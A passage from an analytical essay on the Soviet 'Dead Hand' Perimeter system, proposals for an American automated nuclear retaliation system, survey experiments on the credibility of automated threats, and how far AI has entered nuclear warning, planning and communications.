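3. If one had, did any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work? If they did, and some time passed without further signs of attack (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shut down, on the assumption that people who could order a counterattack were still alive.
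4. If the links were dead, the system transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The last step is left to people. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, mentions a single man with a launch button.

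On this account, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation, like Eisenhower's advance permission to air-defence commanders, except that sensors checked whether the conditions for delegation were met. The officers could refuse, but most of what they knew about the attack would have come from the sensors, because they received authority only after losing contact with everyone who might have told them more.

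### Was it ever fully automatic?

Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every command centre and leader were gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it, without anyone having to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off by accident, Korobushin said the system was off and its operators would activate it only in a crisis.

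Four days later Hines spoke to General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised two chiefs of the General Staff on strategy. In the transcript published by the National Security Archive, Danilevich first said the Soviet military had built the command missiles and that a launch would follow a massive strike that registered as seismic activity. A few minutes later he said an automatic version "can cause accidental nuclear war" and that the military had rejected the idea and never developed it in practice. He then listed "the system of automatic missiles" among the working channels for sending an order.

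Hines and colleagues record that in September 1993 the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said he and his subordinates had designed the seismic, light and radiation sensors that were to launch the command missiles, and that his superiors had approved the design. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then turned it down on General Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". Oddly, Korobushin had himself told Hines that the trigger existed.

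Some of the conflict disappears if we separate two meanings of "automatic". Once in flight, a command rocket could launch missiles from their silos without help from their crews, so this part of the system was automatic even if a person had launched the rocket. An automatic trigger would also have launched the command rocket itself without anyone having to act. If the Soviet Union built the rockets but rejected the trigger, both halves of Danilevich's account can be true. Korobushin's account still doesn't fit, because he named the sensors and said that no one would have to act.

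Katayev supported Korobushin's account, saying that Dead Hand was operational by the early 1980s and that its sensors would launch the command rockets after people had activated it by hand in a crisis. But the two men are not independent witnesses, since Korobushin gave his interview in Katayev's office and Katayev joined in. The records also differ in quality, because Danilevich's words come from a tape, whereas the interviewers wrote up the Korobushin and Surikov conversations from notes. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, list the historian Steven Zaloga and Blair among those who believed that the automatic trigger became operational.

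Blair first made that case in 1993, when he wrote that the Soviet system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead. The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says the system has always needed a person to act before missiles launch. Hoffman says Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic machine and decided it was crazy.

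The evidence favours a semi-automatic system, in which sensors checked for an attack and officers in a bunker decided whether to launch. Yarynich, who worked on the system, gave the most detailed description of it. Surikov had designed the trigger and had no obvious reason to say that his own work came to nothing. Danilevich, who came from a different part of the military establishment, also said that the military had rejected it. Still, the evidence is oral testimony from a few men about a secret system, and it can't rule out an automatic mode that most of them never saw. If Korobushin was right, a government built a machine that could start a nuclear war on its own, but kept it switched off.

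### A reason to wait

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against launching on a false warning. When radar picks up something that might be an attack, a leader who expects to be dead in ten minutes has to choose between launching now and perhaps never launching at all. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, nothing would happen, and if it was real, retaliation would follow anyway. Sensors can also confirm nuclear explosions on home soil much more reliably than radar can confirm a distant launch. "That is why we have the system," Yarynich told Thompson. "To avoid a tragic mistake." WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Soviet veteran, as saying that the point was to "cool down all these hotheads".

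This is a serious argument. Perimeter required an explosion before anyone could fire, which makes it look better than launch on warning in one important way. Its weakness is that the Soviet Union would have lost many of its silo missiles by waiting, and those missiles held most of its nuclear strength. Korobushin said that the Soviet control system was preparing "only" for launch on warning, which suggests that Perimeter served as insurance and did little to slow the main plan. No public record shows a leader using it to delay a decision.

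The Dead Hand could also falsely indicate an attack, which RAND, the American research organisation, treats as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. For this to happen, somebody would have to switch the system on, sensors would have to register an explosion that was not an attack, communications with the General Staff would have to fail, and the bunker crew would have to agree to launch. A crisis makes it likely that the system will be switched on and more likely that communications will fail. An accidental explosion at a Soviet nuclear base could have triggered the sensors.

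Perimeter apparently still exists. Thompson told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert, and Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine". The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* cites an Interfax report from November 2018 in which General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said that Russia had modernised it. He also warned that it might be of little use if the United States put missiles back in Europe. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had told officials that year to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. It is unclear from these statements whether the modernised version includes AI or who now makes the final decision.

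### The case for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists have proposed going further than the Soviet Union probably did. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons were shortening the time a president would have to respond. Ballistic missiles had already cut the warning from hours to minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles, which can fly low and take roundabout routes, might give no warning.

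Lowther and McGiffin weighed three other options. The United States could rebuild its forces to survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near Russia and China, putting them under the same time pressure in the hope that they would negotiate. They saw serious drawbacks in each and offered a fourth, in which the president would choose the responses in advance and an AI system would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct the forces. They conceded that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a machine could not learn nuclear war by playing it millions of times, as a program can learn the board game Go.

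Field (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Strangelove redux*, described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That is a fair description of their fourth option, although they said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, not the choice of remedy.

Despite the name "dead hand", this machine would be very different from Perimeter. The Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership. The American one would act while the missiles were still in the air, on the kind of warning that has so far always been false, and would also choose the size of the response. It would therefore lack the feature that Yarynich thought made Perimeter safe.

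*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) restated the case in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the chosen response that best matched the actual attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest match and authorise the strike. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they disagreed.

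The manual mode has its attractions. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would have no practice when a real attack came. Rehearsing the choices would help, and it needs no AI. They also say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, but the automatic mode seems to contradict this. The president would have chosen the response to a Russian attack in advance, but the machine would decide whether Russia had attacked, so a launch on that basis would be autonomous nuclear use. Agreement among the algorithms offers less protection than it seems to, because shared training data could make them all fail in the same way.

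In *Whither Skynet*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise that new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. A hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time, even if they can't tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. O'Brien accepted that submarines could fire cruise missiles at Washington with little warning, but the Soviet Union had been able to do that decades earlier. He also thought that a machine would cope badly with wartime data, because an enemy would feed American sensors false information before a war and destroy many of them once it began. A program playing Go, by contrast, always has accurate information about where the pieces are.

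O'Brien proposed cheaper alternatives. The United States could use mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, or send submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. Any of these would make retaliation likely even after Washington was destroyed, and a person would still make the decision. In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin stress the growth of the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals, but more enemy warheads do not make submarines at sea easier to find. As long as the submarines can hide, O'Brien's argument about retaliation is stronger. The remaining argument for speed is that the missiles in silos might not survive, which is the old argument for launch on warning, but with the president removed from the decision.

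They also cite an American precedent, saying that early B-52 bombers carried a "dead man's switch" that would detonate the nuclear bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The switch could set off a nuclear weapon by itself, but only during a mission that people had already ordered.

### Tying one's own hands

A machine might also make a threat more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in the 1960s with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that only one of them can swerve. A nuclear threat is hard to believe for the same reason as a promise not to swerve. If attacking another nuclear power would be suicidal, the other side has good reason to expect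 a sane leader to back down at the last moment, whereas a computer programmed to carry out the threat would launch anyway.

Some simple algebra shows what such a threat needs. Suppose a country gains *G* by defying a threat if no attack follows, and loses *L* if one does. Let *p* be the chance of an attack if it defies the threat, and *q* the chance of an attack even if it gives in. Giving in is the better choice when

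(*p* − *q*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If *L* is a hundred times *G* and giving in is perfectly safe, a *p* of about 1 per cent is enough. This is why Schelling thought that a threat could work even if it left the outcome partly to chance. But the threat's effect depends mostly on the difference between *p* and *q*. If a machine might fire at any moment, whatever the other country does, that country has little reason to give in.

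In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Each described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on. The researchers asked respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should join the attack anyway.

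| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Defying the threat | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without | No statistically significant difference | Support about 9 points lower with automation |
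| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The results of Study 1 fit the theory best, but it also used the strongest wording, telling people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for Study 2 because a real system might well have an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but it was no longer clear whether automation affected their willingness to defy it. Even in Study 1, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin, whichever version they had read.

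The MPs' answers are harder to explain. According to the theory, automation works by making an attack seem more likely, but the MPs thought an attack equally likely in both versions and still became less willing to risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the fact, and the sample was small. Each MP also read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

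The accident figures in Study 1 are also a problem for Schwartz and Horowitz's suggestion that fear of an accident could push a target to back down. Automation raised the expected chance of an attack by about as much when NATO obeyed as when it did not, so the gap between *p* and *q* barely changed. A respondent comparing only those risks would have had little new reason to give in. People may instead have hoped that giving in would end the crisis and get the machine switched off.

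Schwartz and Horowitz describe their results as modest and somewhat inconsistent. The experiments show that an automated threat can shift some opinions, including those of politicians, in a direction that would help an aggressor, but not that a government under attack would retreat.

### Who would believe that the machine was on?

Respondents in the experiments also learned from their own intelligence services that the machine existed and was running. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, which is the hardest part of the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain why in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. No state would hand over its source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. If the threat worked, every state would also have a reason to claim that it had such a machine without taking the risk of building one. Schwartz and Horowitz think a public announcement,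 a demonstration or intercepted messages could still make the claim believable enough to worry an opponent.

An off switch also weakens the threat of automatic launch, because a leader who can turn the machine off can still back down, and the other side knows it. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing, but nobody could then stop a mistake. If both sides did this, neither could back down.

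Perimeter offers little support for the commitment argument, because Moscow kept it secret. In a passage in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson explains that Soviet officials were secretive by habit, feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and had built it partly to restrain themselves. Its most prominent use as a public threat came decades later, in the summer of 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, referred to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump did not back down, and announced that he had moved two submarines. The exchange was only a weak test of the argument, however, because Medvedev did not claim that anyone had switched the system on.

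### Why leaders refuse

Leaders have reason to reject delegation because they would lose control over the most important decision they could make. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that a president may be unwilling even to choose responses in advance. Those choices would have to fit situations nobody had foreseen, such as a small attack during peace talks or a launch by a rebellious commander.

The other main reason governments hesitate to let a machine launch is the risk of accidents. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and an automatic system in his place would have needed a rule that led it to the same conclusion. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the system might be hacked by an enemy, or by a third country that wanted a war between two others. Danilevich rejected an automatic trigger, saying that "automation is automation", even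 though his country had more reason than most to want one.

Danilevich also said that Soviet planners came to rely instead on a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could not expect to destroy. They calculated that a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. A country with such a reserve can wait until it is certain of an attack and still retaliate, even if its capital is destroyed, provided that somebody has the authority to give the order. However, the reserve does not make an aggressive threat more credible, so it removes only the defensive reason for delegating the launch decision to a machine.

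The United States, Britain and France have the least to gain from automated launch because they keep missile submarines at sea. China's position is improving as its arsenal grows from roughly 600 warheads towards a projected 1,500 by 2035. Russia also has submarines and mobile missiles, but it has long feared a strike that kills its leaders, and it has an existing system it could adapt and a record of nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz think the temptation would grow if a country were losing a conventional war and its leaders were ready to gamble. Russia issued a statement on human control in 2026, but it could face that situation in a war with NATO.

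North Korea probably has the strongest reason to let a machine launch. Its arsenal is small, its enemies have openly practised strikes on its leadership, and it has no proven submarine force that could retaliate after an attack. A law it adopted in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the missiles, and there is no public evidence that a machine would. Relying on officers would be simpler, but Kim Jong Un would have to trust them with the weapons while he was alive and rely on them to follow his orders if he were killed.

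## How much AI is in nuclear command systems today?

No public evidence shows that any state has given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI is entering nuclear command at an earlier stage, in the systems that collect and interpret the information people use to make decisions. This use is more relevant to de facto control than to delegated control, because a president can keep the launch decision and still depend on software to know whether an attack is under way.

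Accounts of how much AI is in nuclear command systems differ, partly because definitions differ. Mishra and Reiner, who count programs that follow fixed rules, describe AI as having been part of nuclear operations for decades. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this older automation from the computers that tracked bombers in the 1950s to the satellites that could recognise the heat of a missile launch by the 1970s. Software that learns from data has a much shorter history. Some of it is deployed, meaning operators already use it. Other uses are funded, meaning the government is paying for development or inviting bids; proposed, meaning officials or analysts only say they want them; or suspected, meaning outsiders infer them from indirect signs.

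### Early warning and threat assessment

The machines closest to the sensors still run mostly on fixed rules. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated.

The best-documented newer tool is Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for the warning command NORAD. According to Mishra and Reiner, these data used to stay in separate systems, which kept NORAD from seeing the whole picture, and operators can now assess threats faster. But NORAD watches for aircraft and cruise missiles as well as ICBMs, and this account does not establish that the officers who assess an ICBM attack rely on Pathfinder.

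Other projects aim to reduce false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In November 2026 Agahi still treated its success as an open question. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. Hays reports that the military is also exploring AI that could tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

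In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats (DIU, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*). Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, described the project as an attempt to cut through the confusion of missile defence. Under DIU's specification, new data would have to reach the operator's display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software would also have to attach a confidence score to its alerts and show where the data came from.

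DIU wants the software to produce both displays for people and data feeds that can drive automated command systems. The alerts must work with an analyst in the loop, with a person on the loop, or in a fully automated process. The military could therefore buy the software for analysts, then later remove the analysts and keep using the same software.

Agahi treats this project as a sign of how AI might enter nuclear warning. That is a reasonable guess, since missile defence and nuclear command deal with the same missiles. But DIU did not write its specification specifically for nuclear command, and a request for bids only shows what the Pentagon wants. The officers who assess an attack now have about three minutes to do so. If such a tool reached them, a five-second answer could leave nearly all of that time to check it, or commanders could decide that the step no longer needs three minutes.

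### Intelligence analysis

AI is most firmly established in intelligence analysis, though mainly outside nuclear command. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven Smart System was fully operational, after about 550 people had used it in exercises.

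Mishra and Reiner go further and describe AI that monitors mobile missile launchers and submarines, and language software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. These uses are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than for Pathfinder because Mishra and Reiner don't name a specific system.

A more troubling possibility is that AI will guide attacks on an enemy's missiles before launch. The military calls these operations "left of launch", and they include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes. In June 2026, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argued from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch and select what to attack to prevent it. This remains a suspicion, because a contract can show that the military bought a tool but seldom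 shows how officers use it. If the suspicion is right, AI would be acting before the first step in the launch sequence, when no sensor has detected a missile and no second kind of sensor can confirm the AI's prediction.

### Planning strike options

Strategic Command has said openly that it wants to use AI for planning. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he gave an example, quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). If a president asked for something outside the prepared plans, Cotton said, he would have to promise an answer in a couple of hours, but he wanted AI to help him return with options in a couple of minutes. He also wanted help with processing intelligence and tracking the condition of his own forces. He said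 he did not want a system like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which tries to launch the missiles itself.

In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that he needed more data scientists to make full use of it. Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll listed these as two parts of a larger effort, so his remark doesn't establish that the AI is going into nuclear command.

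Planning tools for non-nuclear war are more developed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that uses software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Strategic Command could adapt such a tool to nuclear planning, but there is no public evidence that it has.

Planning comes between the assessment of an attack and the president's decision. A president with seven minutes can consider only a few options, so software that selects them would strongly influence the decision even if it never recommended one. Hays also suggests using AI after a first strike to work out which forces and communications have survived. Human planners would then have little information and might be working from damaged headquarters. The AI would work from the same poor information but could process it faster.

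### Communications, cyber defence, maintenance and training

In 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, planning director of the Air Force command that runs the bombers and silo missiles, proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for sending the president's order to the crews. According to TWZ, he expected future networks to send signals "in 100 different directions", with some paths compromised and no human operator able to tell which.

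Neuman also said that a person must stay in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot tell which paths are compromised would also struggle to notice that the machine had chosen a bad one. Routing software could affect who takes part in a launch decision, even though it would not make the decision itself. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally bypass key decision-makers, in effect moving authority to whoever was still connected.

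At the same event, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures, plan upgrades and spot trends in cyberattacks. Hays also describes funded work by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on software agents that would defend important military networks without waiting for a person. There is no public evidence that these agents are used in nuclear networks. Hays suggests training simulators in which AI plays the enemy. He rates maintenance and training as low-risk, which is reasonable because an error there would usually waste money or practice time and people would have a chance to correct it.

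The table brings together the American evidence. The last two rows cover the steps closest to the weapon.

| Function | Place on the chain | Status of learned AI | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sensor to warning officers | Data fusion deployed at NORAD; missile filters in development | Good for fusion, but its role in ICBM warning is unclear |
| Intelligence analysis | Before and during a warning | Deployed in the wider military | Strong for the wider military; weak for nuclear command |
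| Threat assessment | Warning officers to president | DIU invited bids in 2026 | Strong that the Pentagon wants it; none that nuclear officers use it |
| Planning of strike options | Briefing before the decision | In development, according to Strategic Command | Moderate: official statements, but no named system |
| Communications routing | President to crews | Proposed | Strong for the proposal; none for use |
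| Cyber defence | Every link | Research funded; nuclear use proposed | Moderate for research; none for nuclear use |
| Maintenance | Supports every link | Proposed by the Space Force; Mishra and Reiner describe it as in use | Weak for current use, because they name no nuclear system |
| Training | Outside the chain | Proposed; Mishra and Reiner describe it as in use | Weak for current use, for the same reason |
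| Unlocking and arming | Crews to weapon | Discussed by analysts such as Hays | No evidence of use or of a plan |
| Launch authority | The decision itself | Rejected by American officials | No evidence in any state |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, made the broader claim that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This seems too strong for the United States. Six months earlier, Neuman had said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of nuclear command, and Cotton had told the Senate about opportunities to bring it into the "nuclear systems architecture". Hays was more accurate in writing, in January 2026, that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision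 points. Officials want AI in the network, but they have not publicly approved it for the steps where people judge an attack or order a launch.

### Replacing isolated hardware with networked software

Much of the American network dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing large parts of it. The Space Force is building new infrared warning satellites and a ground system for them called FORGE. The Air Force has awarded a $13 billion contract for aircraft to replace the flying command posts that would carry national leaders in a nuclear war. These projects do not require AI, but they remove several obstacles to adding it later.

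Old equipment makes it hard to add AI to nuclear command systems. Until 2019, the system that sends launch orders to American missile crews stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. An analogue circuit, which works with continuous electrical signals, generally does one job in one place. To connect it to an AI system, engineers would have to convert its signals into digital data, store that data and build a link to send it elsewhere. They would also have little to train the AI on if nobody had kept past signals.

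A modern digital sensor produces data in a standard format that any authorised program on the network can read. Engineers can train a model on years of saved data and install it as a software update, perhaps at first only to sort alerts for an analyst. For example, DIU's September request specifies open standards, multi-year data storage and components that engineers can upgrade separately. Adding AI to a 1960s radar would have been a large engineering project with its own budget, but on a modern network it can be a routine upgrade that attracts much less attention.

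Isolation also protected the old equipment, because an attacker cannot easily reach an analogue circuit over the internet. Hays expects the danger to grow where old systems connect to new ones, since an attacker could use those connections to insert false data or block messages. Keeping the old equipment is also risky, because it wears out and spare parts disappear. But the replacements will probably last for decades, and Hays thinks they may still be in use when AI systems far exceed human abilities. Limits that engineers build into them now would then have to hold against much more capable software.

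### Links to the wider military network

The Pentagon also wants to connect nuclear command to the rest of the armed forces. Its plan, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), would let sensors and weapons of every service share data. The plan's 2022 strategy divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act", as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI is central to "make sense", where software organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. The strategy's fourth line of effort is to integrate nuclear command into this system.

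Linking nuclear command to CJADC2, the AI-assisted network, is official policy, but there is little public evidence that the link works yet. Hays describes CJADC2 as focused on conventional operations, and adds that the Air Force has not formally extended its contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, to nuclear operations. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said the Pentagon still needed a framework to guide CJADC2 spending and measure progress.

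AI can influence a nuclear decision without any such link. Suppose a program searching satellite images mistakes trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base, and an analyst includes the finding in an intelligence summary. An hour later a satellite detects a possible launch, and the officers assessing it consider the international situation, as they should. The summary makes the warning seem more credible, even though every computer inside nuclear command runs on fixed rules. Shanahan considers this kind of indirect influence "all but certain" and worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading. Tracing an AI contribution could be difficult, because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more systems outside nuclear command supply them with information.

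### Russia and China

Little official information is available about AI in Russian and Chinese nuclear command systems. President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this agreement does not rule out AI in warning or planning. Russian statements about modernising Perimeter do not make clear whether it now includes AI. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, testified to Congress that Russia claimed in February 2024 to have upgraded 95 per cent of its nuclear forces, but this figure covers many kinds of weapons and doesn't measure AI.

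Procurement records could provide firmer evidence. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) discusses AI and nuclear risk in Russia, China and several other states, but cites no tender or contract that links AI to nuclear command in Russia or China. This is weak evidence that no such contracts exist, because both governments would probably keep them secret and much of the relevant record is in Russian and Chinese.

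The remaining evidence is Western inference. Nazir and Imtiaz write that the United States, Russia and China are all integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". Their Chinese examples are AI in warship management, language models that evaluate threats, and unmanned vehicles for surveillance and attack. Their Russian examples are hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which might shorten warning times but are not AI. None of these examples is a nuclear command system. Hays advises American planners to expect more sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese nuclear command, which is a sensible precaution but only a forecast.

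These inferences can still affect policy. Neuman argued that the United States would lose if it did not consider AI in nuclear command. Planners in Moscow and Beijing can read that statement and DIU's request for bids, and conclude the same about their own countries. Shanahan warns that even the belief that a rival is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising.

### The other nuclear states

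Almost nothing is public about AI in British or French nuclear command. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly stated that people would keep control of decisions on nuclear use, but the statement did not mention AI.

India and Pakistan are both adding AI to their conventional forces. Nazir and Imtiaz report that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. They also describe AI in the management systems of Indian warships that can carry nuclear weapons, but these systems run the ships' equipment, not their weapons. They cite the same report for this claim and for very similar findings about China, so one of the attributions may be a mistake. Pakistan has warned the United Nations that AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and accidents, but this warning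 does not show what its own forces use.

Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to generate targets in Gaza. The strikes were conventional, and no public evidence connects the software to Israel's nuclear forces. Outsiders know almost nothing about the computers or procedures behind a North Korean launch decision, so they cannot confirm or rule out that AI is involved.

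### The case for using AI

Officials argue for AI mainly because they have too much data and too little time. Cotton complained that terabytes of information would otherwise "hit the floor", meaning that his command would collect the data but never use it. Software can examine all of it, compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and detect odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. Agahi considers this last use especially valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

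If only one alarm in 10,000 came from a real attack, and an AI filter passed 99 per cent of real attacks but only 1 per cent of false alarms, officers would see about 101 of every 10,000 alarms. This would be a large improvement, since each false alarm is a chance for a mistake. But about 100 of the 101 would still be false, and the filter would have classified each of them as credible. It would also have a 1 per cent chance of discarding the real attack. These error rates are hard to measure because engineers can try a filter on data from missile tests and space launches but have no recordings of a nuclear attack.

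The conservative Heritage Foundation has made a different argument, that AI could help predict how an enemy will react. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a war in which American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. An AI model of China's leaders and forces might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders could compare such estimates for several strike options and choose one less likely to lead to nuclear war. Peters wants them to treat the model as one input among several and says it should never have authority over targets or courses of action.

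Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it, but establishing that it can is difficult. People can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rains on such days. Nobody can do this for a nuclear strike on Guam, so an estimate of 1 per cent would look as authoritative as one of 30 per cent. Researchers could test such models on past conventional crises and reject those that failed, but the rest would still be untested on nuclear decisions. The more modest use of AI, to suggest enemy reactions that planners had overlooked, is easier to defend because it does not depend on accurate percentages.

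Faster planning could also help prevent a hasty launch. A president who can get a new option in two minutes depends less on prepared strike plans and may find a smaller response or a reason to wait. But this helps only if commanders give the president the time they save. Hays therefore wants modernisation to put resilience before speed, so that the network keeps working when parts of it fail and leaders do not have to act before they lose contact with their forces. Sturdier communications offer the clearest benefit, because a president who trusts that an order will still get through after an attack has less reason to send it beforehand.

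### Shanahan's reasons for caution

Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research, and accepts that it could improve early warning. He worries most about many AI systems passing their outputs to one another. A small error in one model can become an input to the next, and operators who are short of time may accept the result because several systems appear to give the same answer. People have tested each system separately, but no simulation can reproduce the whole network in a real crisis.

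This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that AI makes mistakes, because better models do not necessarily resolve it. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but people and other programs also check its output less. Agahi cites the 2026 war with Iran as a warning against relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. During that war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

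Shanahan also judged the large language models of September 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence work that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved quickly since then and may no longer be as brittle. Opacity remains a problem, because an officer with three minutes needs to know why the software is reporting an incoming missile. Shanahan expects analysts to use chatbots for ordinary work whose results are later used in nuclear planning, so he wants them to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and commanders would at least know which conclusions to question.

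He also sees enormous risks in AI agents, which can act across several networks without waiting for instructions. It is easier to direct an agent towards a task than to enforce a complete list of things it must not do. The cyber-defence agents in DARPA's research, for example, would be useful because they could disconnect or reroute part of a network faster than a person could, but in a nuclear crisis the part they disconnected might be carrying a warning or an order.

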